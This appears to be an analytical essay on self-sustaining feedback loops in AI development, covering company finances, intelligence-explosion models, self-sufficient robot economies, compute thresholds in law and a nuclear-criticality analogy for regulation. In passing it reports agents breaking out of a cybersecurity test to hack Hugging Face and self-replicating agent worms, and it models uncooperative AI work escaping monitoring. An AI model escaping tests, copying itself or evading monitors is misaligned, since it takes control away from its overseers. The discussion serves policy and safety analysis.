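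Companies also have to decide how fast to expand their computing before they know their revenue. Amodei said in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. These figures are probably annual rates reached at the end of each year, because Anthropic later reported only $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

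If a company expects revenue to grow tenfold a year and orders computing two years ahead, it orders enough for a hundred times its current revenue. If revenue grows only fivefold a year, it rises 25-fold, a quarter of what the company planned for. According to the blog jitendra.co, Amodei said that if a company bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned $800 billion, there would be "no hedge on earth" to save it from bankruptcy. He concluded that AI companies should plan for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and for trillions only once the revenue is proven.

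### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic passed break-even in the second quarter of 2026 and fell back below it in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million followed by an operating loss of $567 million, although revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing it bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts. The third quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which the company would have made a profit.

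OpenAI is much further from break-even. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, even though revenue rose by around half (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The next table excludes stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, the donation charges. Its last column follows from the profit margins the two companies reported.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Revenue per dollar of cost |
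|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion | $1.23 |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | about +$2.6 billion | $1.18 |
| OpenAI, second | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | $0.40 |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $0.48 |

OpenAI's revenue per dollar of cost improved, but its loss still grew because its spending rose by about $4 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's stock-based pay for the third quarter at $2.6 billion. Including that pay in costs lowers revenue per dollar of cost from $0.48 to about $0.43.

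Anthropic's average margin is above break-even, but its growth depends on the margin on additional revenue. Between the two quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its adjusted profit by about $0.35 billion, so it kept about 6 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 19 cents of the average dollar in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term computing to replace more expensive computing, which could raise the margin again.

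Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, the bill would be about $22 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. One more quarter of 47 percent growth would take revenue to $25 billion. But customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Anthropic would still have to meet its commitments.

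The accounts do not show whether OpenAI's existing products pay for themselves. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion. If more than $10.9 billion of that went into models not yet on sale, the existing products covered their own costs, as in Amodei's illustration. Otherwise, they lost money.

### When investors stop paying

Investors' money acts like the neutron source in a subcritical reactor. OpenAI's third-quarter costs fit the formula for a settled total, because an outside input of $10.9 billion divided by (1 − 0.48) gives about $21 billion. If investors put in 50 percent more each quarter and the ratio of revenue to costs stayed at 0.48, OpenAI's spending and revenue would both grow by 50 percent a quarter. Outsiders who saw only the revenue growth couldn't tell whether investors or the company itself had paid for it.

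Anthropic depends much less on this input. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share-sale documents that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. The money still helps Anthropic grow, because suppliers are more willing to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that has so much in the bank.

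Suppose two companies have identical accounts, each earning $10 billion a quarter and spending $21 billion, and investors stop funding them. Both have to cut their spending by more than half, and they stop training new models. The first has loyal customers and needs only $6 billion a quarter to serve them, so it has $4 billion left for research. The second loses a third of its customers each quarter to rivals with better models. Its revenue falls to $6.7 billion, then $4.4 billion, and it can never afford to train a new model.

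Companies that borrow have a harder time when growth stops, because they still owe interest on the money they have spent. Suppose cloud companies sold $300 billion of bonds to pay for AI data centres. At 5 percent interest, they would owe $15 billion a year whether or not customers came.

When companies finance their own customers, outside money can look like revenue. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker records $10 billion of sales, although no customer outside the two companies has paid for anything. An AI company's revenue can also include investors' money if some of its customers are unprofitable start-ups. Suppose such start-ups provide a fifth of the revenue of a company that breaks even. If investors abandoned the whole industry, that company would earn 80 cents for every dollar it spends. Measuring each company's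 ratio of revenue to spending separately would miss this, just as measuring one laboratory's research gain can miss a loop that runs through several.

Break-even matters most at that moment because lenders and shareholders can stop a company that depends on their money, but have much less power over one that buys its computing with its own revenue and can keep growing when the rest of the industry shrinks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Under that plan, revenue would pay for the computing that AI uses to improve itself, so the two loops could have a combined gain above one even if neither did alone.

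### From software to chips to factories

Companies spend much of their computing budgets on chips that other companies design and make. AI could also speed up that work. Forethought distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of chip designers and equipment makers, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and do all the work those factories depend on, including mining the raw materials.

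Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, AI companies can generate the training data themselves, and building a new model takes months. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice in firms that do not build AI, and testing a new design takes physical experiments. Automating chip production requires advanced robots, and a new factory takes years to build.

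Later loops would add to the earlier ones, giving three possible intelligence explosions. The table shows Forethought's March 2025 estimates, which it calls very rough. The odds apply if AI has taken over all the work in the second column, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. "Room to grow" is how far effective computing (the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency) could rise before reaching physical limits.

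| Explosion | Work that AI does | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI technology | also chip research | Many months | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full stack | also mining, building and running factories | Years | about 90% | 10²³ times |

The odds rise down the table because the loops add up and the later ones look stronger. Each doubling of all spending on chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much better return than any estimate for software. Research labour accounts for only part of that spending. If its share were a third, automating it would give a gain of about 5/3, or 1.7, still above one. Forethought puts the odds for this loop alone at only 65 percent, partly because chips are getting closer to physical limits.

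Chip production starts almost exactly at the acceleration threshold. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the number of both grows at a constant percentage rate. Any improvement in the robots pushes the loop above the threshold, while scarcer minerals push it below. Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past and gives this loop alone an 80 percent chance of accelerating.

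The strongest loops are therefore also the slowest, and the software loop could cross the threshold first and then fall back below it. Forethought describes a "bumpy" future in which software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until chips and factories speed it up again years later. Researchers who saw software progress slow might conclude that the danger had passed, even though the loops most likely to accelerate had not yet started.

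The three kinds of explosion would also be visible in different places. A single American company could have a software explosion that few outsiders noticed. A chip technology explosion would involve the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, while a full-stack explosion would show up in statistics on electricity, steel and construction.

### When weak loops add up

Forethought's estimates mostly concern technology, but money adds another loop. Davidson and colleagues' model combines feedback between research fields with feedback through the economy. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

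A much simpler model with one research loop and one money loop shows how this works. Suppose effective computing rises by 10 percent and AI does all software research. With r = 0.7, the extra research eventually makes software 7 percent more efficient. The next rounds add 4.9 percent, 3.4 percent and so on, so the loop fades. The extra computing also makes the economy more productive. If 10 percent more effective computing raises income by 4 percent and a constant share of income is spent on chips, the number of chips rises by 4 percent. That loop fades even faster, from 4 percent to 1.6 to 0.6.

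But both start from effective computing, which depends on software and on chips. The first round adds 7 percent through software and 4 percent through chips, or about 11 percent in all, and the next adds about 12. Growth accelerates although neither loop would sustain it alone. If y is the percentage by which income rises when effective computing rises by 1 percent, the condition is

r + y > 1,

or 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the example. The size of the share that goes on chips doesn't matter for this condition, as long as it stays constant. Whether a country spends 1 percent or 10 percent of its income on chips, it can buy twice as many when its income doubles. A larger share only makes growth faster. This differs from the population of agents, where an owner who takes out part of the revenue lowers the gain.

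In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years even though AI does only 5 percent of the work outside software research. The high returns to chip research suggest how such a small share could matter. If doubling chip research doubles performance five times and AI does 5 percent of that research, AI adds 5 × 0.05, or 0.25, to the sum in the simple model. With r = 0.8, this would raise the total from 0.8 to 1.05, before counting the money loop.

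The six-year figure is weaker evidence than the general result because it starts from full automation of software research, which has not happened. The timing also depends heavily on how strong the loops are, and a sum only slightly above one would take far longer than six years to produce a visible explosion. As with other models that reach infinity, some limit outside the model would slow growth before it became infinite. One likely limit is that chip factories take years to build.

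The two channels are also harder to combine in practice than in theory. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models to develop the next ones, which covers the software loop. A boost to the wider economy would also require other firms to use AI widely, and that can take much longer than training a model.

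#### The bottleneck objection

Economists often reply that the slowest parts of an economy limit its growth. A country could have a billion AI researchers and still have to wait for a power line, a planning permit or a clinical trial. As with research, if people must still do 10 percent of the essential tasks, even unlimited AI could raise output at most about tenfold.

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Suppose the limit on output is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people must do. If that share halves every year, the limit doubles every year, but if it halves every decade, the limit grows by about 7 percent a year, which is fast for a rich country but not explosive.

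The model can still hold despite this objection, but the question becomes how fast the human share shrinks. Software progress is a poor guide to that speed, because the hardest tasks to automate are often physical and a firm may have little reason to automate the last few. Rapid growth could begin while people still do essential work, but growth that needs no people would require automating every essential task.

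### AI that needs no human labour

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. Machines could then make more machines, so the number of workers would no longer limit the number of machines in use.

A population of robots grows if its reproduction number, the average number of new robots each one builds before wearing out, is above one. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours of robot work to mine the materials for a robot, make its parts and assemble it. A robot that works 20 hours a day for three years supplies about 22,000 hours. If nine tenths of those hours go into running power stations, mines and data centres, about 2,200 are left for building robots, and the reproduction number is 1.1. If robots wore out after two years, the reproduction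 number would be about 0.7 and the population would shrink.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, calls AI that has passed this point self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss the idea in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Self-sufficient AI would control enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing its own population without any mental or physical work from people. If a plague killed everyone, it could repair its power plants, make new chips and keep growing. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and that an AI would need to reach it to wipe out humanity and survive.

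Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

#### Bodies, brains and repairs

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which AI companies are improving quickly. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better software would have many robots to run on. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have dense touch sensors and can handle fragile things, and human bodies heal and keep working for decades. A robot that had to return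 to the factory every week for a new elbow motor would not pay for itself.

Frequent repairs lower the robots' reproduction number because each robot works fewer hours and more hours go to maintenance. Lee's point about reliability therefore implies that the robots' gain is far below one, and cheaper manufacturing alone might not raise it to one.

The timing also depends on how many robots are needed. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after about 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits a ten-year forecast if the doubling has begun. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, and does not think such a prototype exists.

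Lee also gives examples of physical technology that spread slowly after it seemed to work. He once wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long 99.99 percent would take. These are fair warnings about timing, although both examples come from before AI could do much of the engineering itself.

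Knowledge may be another obstacle. Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on details nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those details because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. The shortage of chip factories gives companies a strong reason to try both.

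The profit motive may stop driving automation before it is complete, though. Lee observes that a simple robot can often do 90 percent of a job if a person moves the parts into place, which is cheaper than using a humanoid robot. Each company could be right to keep its few remaining workers, and the whole economy would then still depend on people even while AI output grew very quickly.

#### How to see it coming

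Cotra suggests watching weaker milestones that governments could act on, such as how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and how much expertise those people need. Cotra finds it plausible that a large AI population would need only thousands of people among millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need people on site. He agrees, though, that AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

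One way to track this dependence would be to count the hours of human work behind each new unit of computing, including mining, electricity and transport. Counting only the chip maker's own staff would be too narrow, because a factory with almost no employees can still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers. The trend would show how fast the dependence was shrinking but not when it would end. Human hours that fall by 20 percent a year drop by nearly 90 percent in a decade without reaching zero, and the whole system still cannot run without people if even one necessary task requires them.

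Trials without people would provide more evidence. The owner of a mine, power station or chip factory could run it for a month with nobody inside and record what broke, whether the robots repaired it, and which supplies still came from human workers. These trials would test the loop one link at a time, without removing people from the whole economy.

Cotra also considers a different route possible, in which an AI far more intelligent than people directs laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something of the kind, but thinks it could take decades. Such machines would not need an industry of humanoid robots first, so the number of robots and the hours of human work behind each chip could both stay at reassuring levels until shortly before the machines appeared.

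## How these thresholds differ from cutoffs set by convention

People have to agree to stop at a gain of one, or somewhere short of it, because passing it does not force them to stop. Some lines are much easier to agree on than others, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven where and when they would look for a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such answers focal points.

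Limits in war work similarly. Two armies that would both rather avoid poison gas can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but a limit of "some gas" would leave each side guessing how much the other would tolerate.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to slippery slopes in 2012. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less opposed to murder. One pill seems harmless, and the money could do a lot of good. But that pill leaves him slightly less of a pacifist when he decides about the second, and if every version of him would accept a few more, he never stops. He does better to swear at the start that he will take only five, and to give a friend something precious to destroy if he breaks the oath. Alexander called such a stopping place a Schelling fence. Nothing special happens at the fifth pill, but Gandhi stops there because he knows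 that if he ignores the limit, he has no reason to expect to stop at the sixth or the seventh.

An AI company is in a similar position after each new model, with more revenue to protect, investors who paid more for their shares, and AI agents doing more of its work. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that one decision can make the next more likely in many ways, many of which have little to do with people getting used to things. For instance, a data centre built for one model makes the next one cheaper to train. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh adds that fear of a slippery slope can lead people to oppose a moderate step they support in itself. They could accept the step if they trusted a limit to prevent the later ones.

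A natural threshold is not automatically a focal point, because people may not be able to tell when it has been crossed. It is easy to see when water boils, but a feedback loop with a gain of 1.01 looks almost the same as one with a gain of 0.99 for a long time. A round number such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute is easy for everyone to identify, but AI development doesn't change in any particular way at that point.

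### Training computation in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can classify models trained with fewer operations the same way.

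California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its cutoff ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers that train models above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same cutoff. All of these laws let companies train models of any size, so the cutoffs only determine who has to test and report.

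In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports that many used considerably less and that the figures include the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" models.

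Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss strong models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In that incident, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

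As software becomes more efficient, a fixed compute cutoff corresponds to a higher level of ability. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in one year takes about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Lowering the cutoff tenfold makes up for about two years of progress at that rate, and for only one year if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the cutoff to hold it at the same level of ability.

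Lower cutoffs are also harder to enforce. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 32,000 chips for three months, and 10²⁵ take about 3,200. Many more organisations own 3,200 chips than 32,000. This worries backslashN, because some plans for an international agreement would make new training methods public and rely on inspectors watching every cluster big enough to use them.

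### Rules that refer to a feedback loop

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and published a list of red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.

Three leading companies have rules about AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's current threshold. The OpenAI wording comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind wording from the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

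| Rule | What counts as crossing it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, by ability | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| Anthropic, by pace | One year brings as much progress as two years "at baseline", with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect equals giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
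| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, by pace | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind, by ability | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

These rules are about a feedback loop, but their numbers are set by convention. Nothing changes in kind when progress becomes twice or five times as fast. A coding tool that doubled the pace once could meet the twofold cutoff with a gain far below one, while a laboratory whose pace had risen by only 30 percent could already have a gain above one.

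One clause in Anthropic's policy comes closer to the natural threshold by counting a doubling only if continuing the trend also seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. That would rule out the one-off coding tool, because its effect on the pace fades. But the clause does not isolate the gain, since a company that keeps buying more computing power can also expect to keep accelerating.

The Beijing line is stricter than a growth threshold in that an agent crosses it by being able to make one unapproved copy, even if owners would delete its copies faster than it could replace them. It is looser in that a research loop with a gain of 3 could stay within the line as long as a person approved every step. It is also unclear how much one approval covers. In Palisade's test, one instruction was enough for an agent to spread across several machines, and a lawyer could call that instruction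 approval for the whole chain or only for the first copy.

#### Why companies dropped replication

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". This is about as close as any company has come to writing the growth threshold into its rules. The February 2025 version did not include the autonomy threshold.

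Anthropic had already replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint in October 2024, so that a model that reached it would get more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics in April 2025 because it judged that the ability did not yet meet all its criteria for a binding threshold. Those criteria include that the company can measure the ability and that the harm it could cause is plausible, severe and new.

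A model's ability to copy itself is weak evidence that a population of copies would grow, as the companies recognized. That is a reason to replace the old test with an estimate of the reproduction number. Instead, the companies relaxed their rules on self-replication, which a laboratory can study in an isolated network, and kept their rules on AI research, the loop that is hardest for outsiders to measure.

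### How the two kinds of line compare

Before it starts training, a company knows whether it will cross a computation cutoff, because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. But it may not notice when a feedback loop's gain passes one. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it revised the warning to add that it had failed to do so in the past.

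On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company act on a doubling that it will "observe or expect". Benchmark scores show the effect of research done months earlier, so a rule based only on them would take effect too late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected speedup.

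Companies have also relied on tests that their models fail as proof that the models are below a threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how this became harder in early 2026, as models approached the top of the available tests. A score of 95 percent on a hard test gives almost no evidence of what a model cannot do, while a score of 30 percent gives some.

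#### Checking from outside

Chips are physical objects, which makes their use easier to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log what each chip does, so that auditors can check what share of its computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share is 66 percent for a company under no limit and 20 percent for one that has agreed to slow down. They think extra safeguards could keep the audit's error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that declared 20 percent could really be using at most about 26 percent, still far below 66.

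A gain measured with a 6 percent error is much less useful near the threshold. An inspector who measured 0.97 could not tell whether the true value was 0.91 or 1.03, which lead to opposite long-run outcomes. The evidence is also harder to get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and internal monitoring for acceleration. In its later study inside the company, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not (Zinner).

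Deciding whether the pace of AI progress has doubled requires a unit of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each step is the same size. Suppose yearly scores on a test are 80, 90 and 95 percent. Progress has halved if it is measured in points gained, but it is steady if it is measured by the share of errors eliminated, which is half each year. A company and its auditor could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the pace had doubled, a problem that counting operations avoids.

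#### Renegotiation

Someone can always ask why a conventional cutoff was set where it was. The 10²⁶ figure became law in California in September 2025, and nine months later one of the companies it regulates was recommending a different one. The company wanted a stricter cutoff, for good reasons, but a government that has moved a cutoff once, even for good reasons, will find it harder to refuse the next request.

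Lobbying can't change the gain at which a loop starts to sustain itself, but people can still argue about the measured gain. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for the boost to research per index point at about 15 percent and Anthropic's average at about 9 percent, but reasonable changes to their inputs reverse the order. A company that wants to continue would choose the estimate that puts it below the threshold. Several words in Anthropic's rule, including "baseline" and "substantial", could be reinterpreted in the same way.

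Cutoffs set by convention can still last. A driver with 0.079 percent alcohol in the blood is about as dangerous as one with 0.081, but American police and courts apply a limit of 0.08 every day. The limit works because a cheap test shows who is over it, it applies to everyone, and drivers know roughly how to stay below it. These advantages are also the best argument for a computation cutoff. People can apply it now, before scientists settle their disagreement about feedback loops, and a court can tell who broke it.

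#### Who is responsible, and what can be undone

A cutoff of 10²⁶ operations applies to one developer's model, whereas a gain can be a property of a whole industry. In the earlier example of two equal laboratories, where each improvement at one leads to 0.4 improvements at the other, the combined gain stays below one only if each laboratory's own gain is below 0.6. A regulator could cap each laboratory's own gain, but one laboratory might then have to slow down because the other started publishing more. The gain of a population of agents also depends partly on people with no connection to AI, such as the owners of badly protected computers.

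Crossing a conventional cutoff is also easier to undo than crossing a gain of one. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can withdraw it and make the next one smaller. A research loop can fall back below a gain of one, but the AI systems and ideas it produced while above one remain. Copies spreading on other people's machines are the hardest to undo, because bringing their reproduction number below one only starts the decline, and one surviving copy can restart the growth if conditions change.

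The best argument for caring about natural thresholds is that crossing them changes what happens after a mistake. When a feedback loop's gain is below one, a mistake fades by itself, but above one it grows until someone acts. By contrast, a company that slightly exceeds a computation cutoff creates about the same risk as one that stays slightly under it. A computation cutoff also has to move when training becomes more efficient, while the gain threshold stays at one.

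### The 0.95 rule for nuclear fuel

Nuclear regulators combine the two kinds of threshold. Operators store used reactor fuel in racks in a deep pool of water, where it can still sustain a chain reaction if enough of it sits close together. The natural threshold for a chain reaction is a gain of one, and to prevent one in the pool, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criticality accident requirements* sets the legal limit at 0.95.

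The behavior of the neutrons changes only in degree as the gain passes 0.95. By the formula for a subcritical loop, they settle at 20 times what the source supplies at a gain of 0.95, compared with 10 times at 0.9. The limit is set below 1 to leave room for mistakes. The rule requires the operator to calculate the gain as if every rack held the most reactive fuel allowed, and to show that it stays within the limit "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level", which means allowing for errors in the calculation itself.

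Many operators dissolve boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the pool. An operator who does not count on the boron must keep the gain at or below 0.95 in pure water. An operator who does can use it to meet the 0.95 limit, but must also show that the gain would stay below 1 without it, so that boron is never the only thing keeping the fuel subcritical.

The same regulation limits fresh fuel to 5 percent uranium-235 by weight. This is a conventional cutoff on an input, like a limit on training computation. It is easy to check and simplifies the calculation, while the cap on the gain covers what operators do with the fuel.

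The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* (1988) also covers storage outside the reactor site's main systems. It requires that at least two unlikely, independent changes happen before an accident is possible. Safety margins must be "commensurate with the uncertainties in the data and methods", and where practicable the design must rely on spacing and on fixed absorbers, which keep working when staff are tired or in a hurry.

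### What an AI version would need

The nuclear rule transfers most easily to agents that copy themselves. Defenders who delete copies correspond to the boron that absorbs neutrons. A developer would show that an agent's reproduction number stays below 0.95 with ordinary defences, and below one on a network where nobody deletes copies. The developer would run the second test on vulnerable machines, with the model's tendency to refuse removed. The worm in the Toronto experiment would have failed this test, since its reproduction number was roughly 1.5 with no defenders. Perhaps no capable agent could pass once it can reach many vulnerable machines, in which case the developer would have to restrict who could run the agent.

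Human review holds down the gain in AI research, as boron does in the nuclear case. Suppose a laboratory has a gain of 0.9 because only 60 percent of potential improvements get through testing and approval. Without review, its gain would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Under the nuclear rule, the laboratory would not count as safely subcritical, because one management decision to approve work faster would take it past the threshold.

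#### How wide the margin would be

Engineers can usually calculate the gain of a fuel rack to within about 1 percent, so a margin of 5 percent is generous. Estimates for AI research are much less precise. Tadepalli's estimate of the return on efficiency, which must exceed one for progress to sustain its own acceleration, is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The top of the range is 2.4 times the central estimate. If future estimates had errors of the same relative size, the central estimate would have to be below about 0.42 (1/2.4) before a regulator could be confident that the true value was below one.

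An AI version of the 0.95 rule would therefore set a cap of about 0.42, and the current estimate is two and a half times as high. Halving the error on a logarithmic scale would raise the cap to about 0.65. Companies would benefit a lot from better measurements, because each improvement would let them operate closer to the threshold.

A cap on the gain would not cover every danger. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of how people might lose control of AI development. The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into two pools: cooperative work, which makes future systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each pool tends to reproduce itself in the next generation. Some cooperative work also accidentally produces uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage, while monitoring catches and corrects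 part of the uncooperative work.

Suppose that in each generation 3 percent of cooperative work becomes uncooperative, and monitoring corrects 9 percent of uncooperative work. Uncooperative work then has a gain of 0.91, so it would die out if no more were added. With the additions, it settles where the two flows are equal, at 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent of all work. Uncooperative work can therefore make up a quarter of the labour that builds the next AI even though its gain is below one.

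EleutherAI's central estimate is also about 25 percent. Its high-risk line is 10 percent, which it says it set "somewhat arbitrarily". In the simplified model, halving the leakage would lower the share only to 14 percent. In EleutherAI's fuller model, the share would fall to just under 10 percent, presumably because having fewer uncooperative systems also improves the monitoring. Making detection and repair three to six times as effective would have a similar effect.

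The 20 percent line is conventional because the model has no single moment of handing over control. In its typical failing path, the uncooperative share passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI labour first doubles the speed of AI development. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months. Observed misbehaviour usually rises along the way, but EleutherAI found that every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same. It recommends measuring, among other things, reproduction numbers for uncooperative behaviour through channels such as poisoned training data and autonomous replication.

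#### Something to pull back

Fermi's team could lower the pile's gain by pushing a cadmium strip back in. Cutting the computing used for AI research, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal, would not lower the gain in Jones's model, where it does not depend on how many chips a company has. Reducing the share of computing for capability research from 66 to 20 percent would slow the loop a great deal but leave its gain unchanged. The slowdown would still give people time, but a supercritical loop would keep accelerating from a lower speed.

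Requiring people to do a tenth of the research tasks would lower the gain itself. It would limit the speedup to tenfold, which would eventually bring the gain below one however good the AI became. Such a rule would work like a fixed absorber, as long as companies did not reduce the human share to signing off on the AI's work. The NRC's requirement that failures be independent also applies here. Human review and AI monitoring would count as two barriers only if the AI systems doing the research could not influence the monitors.

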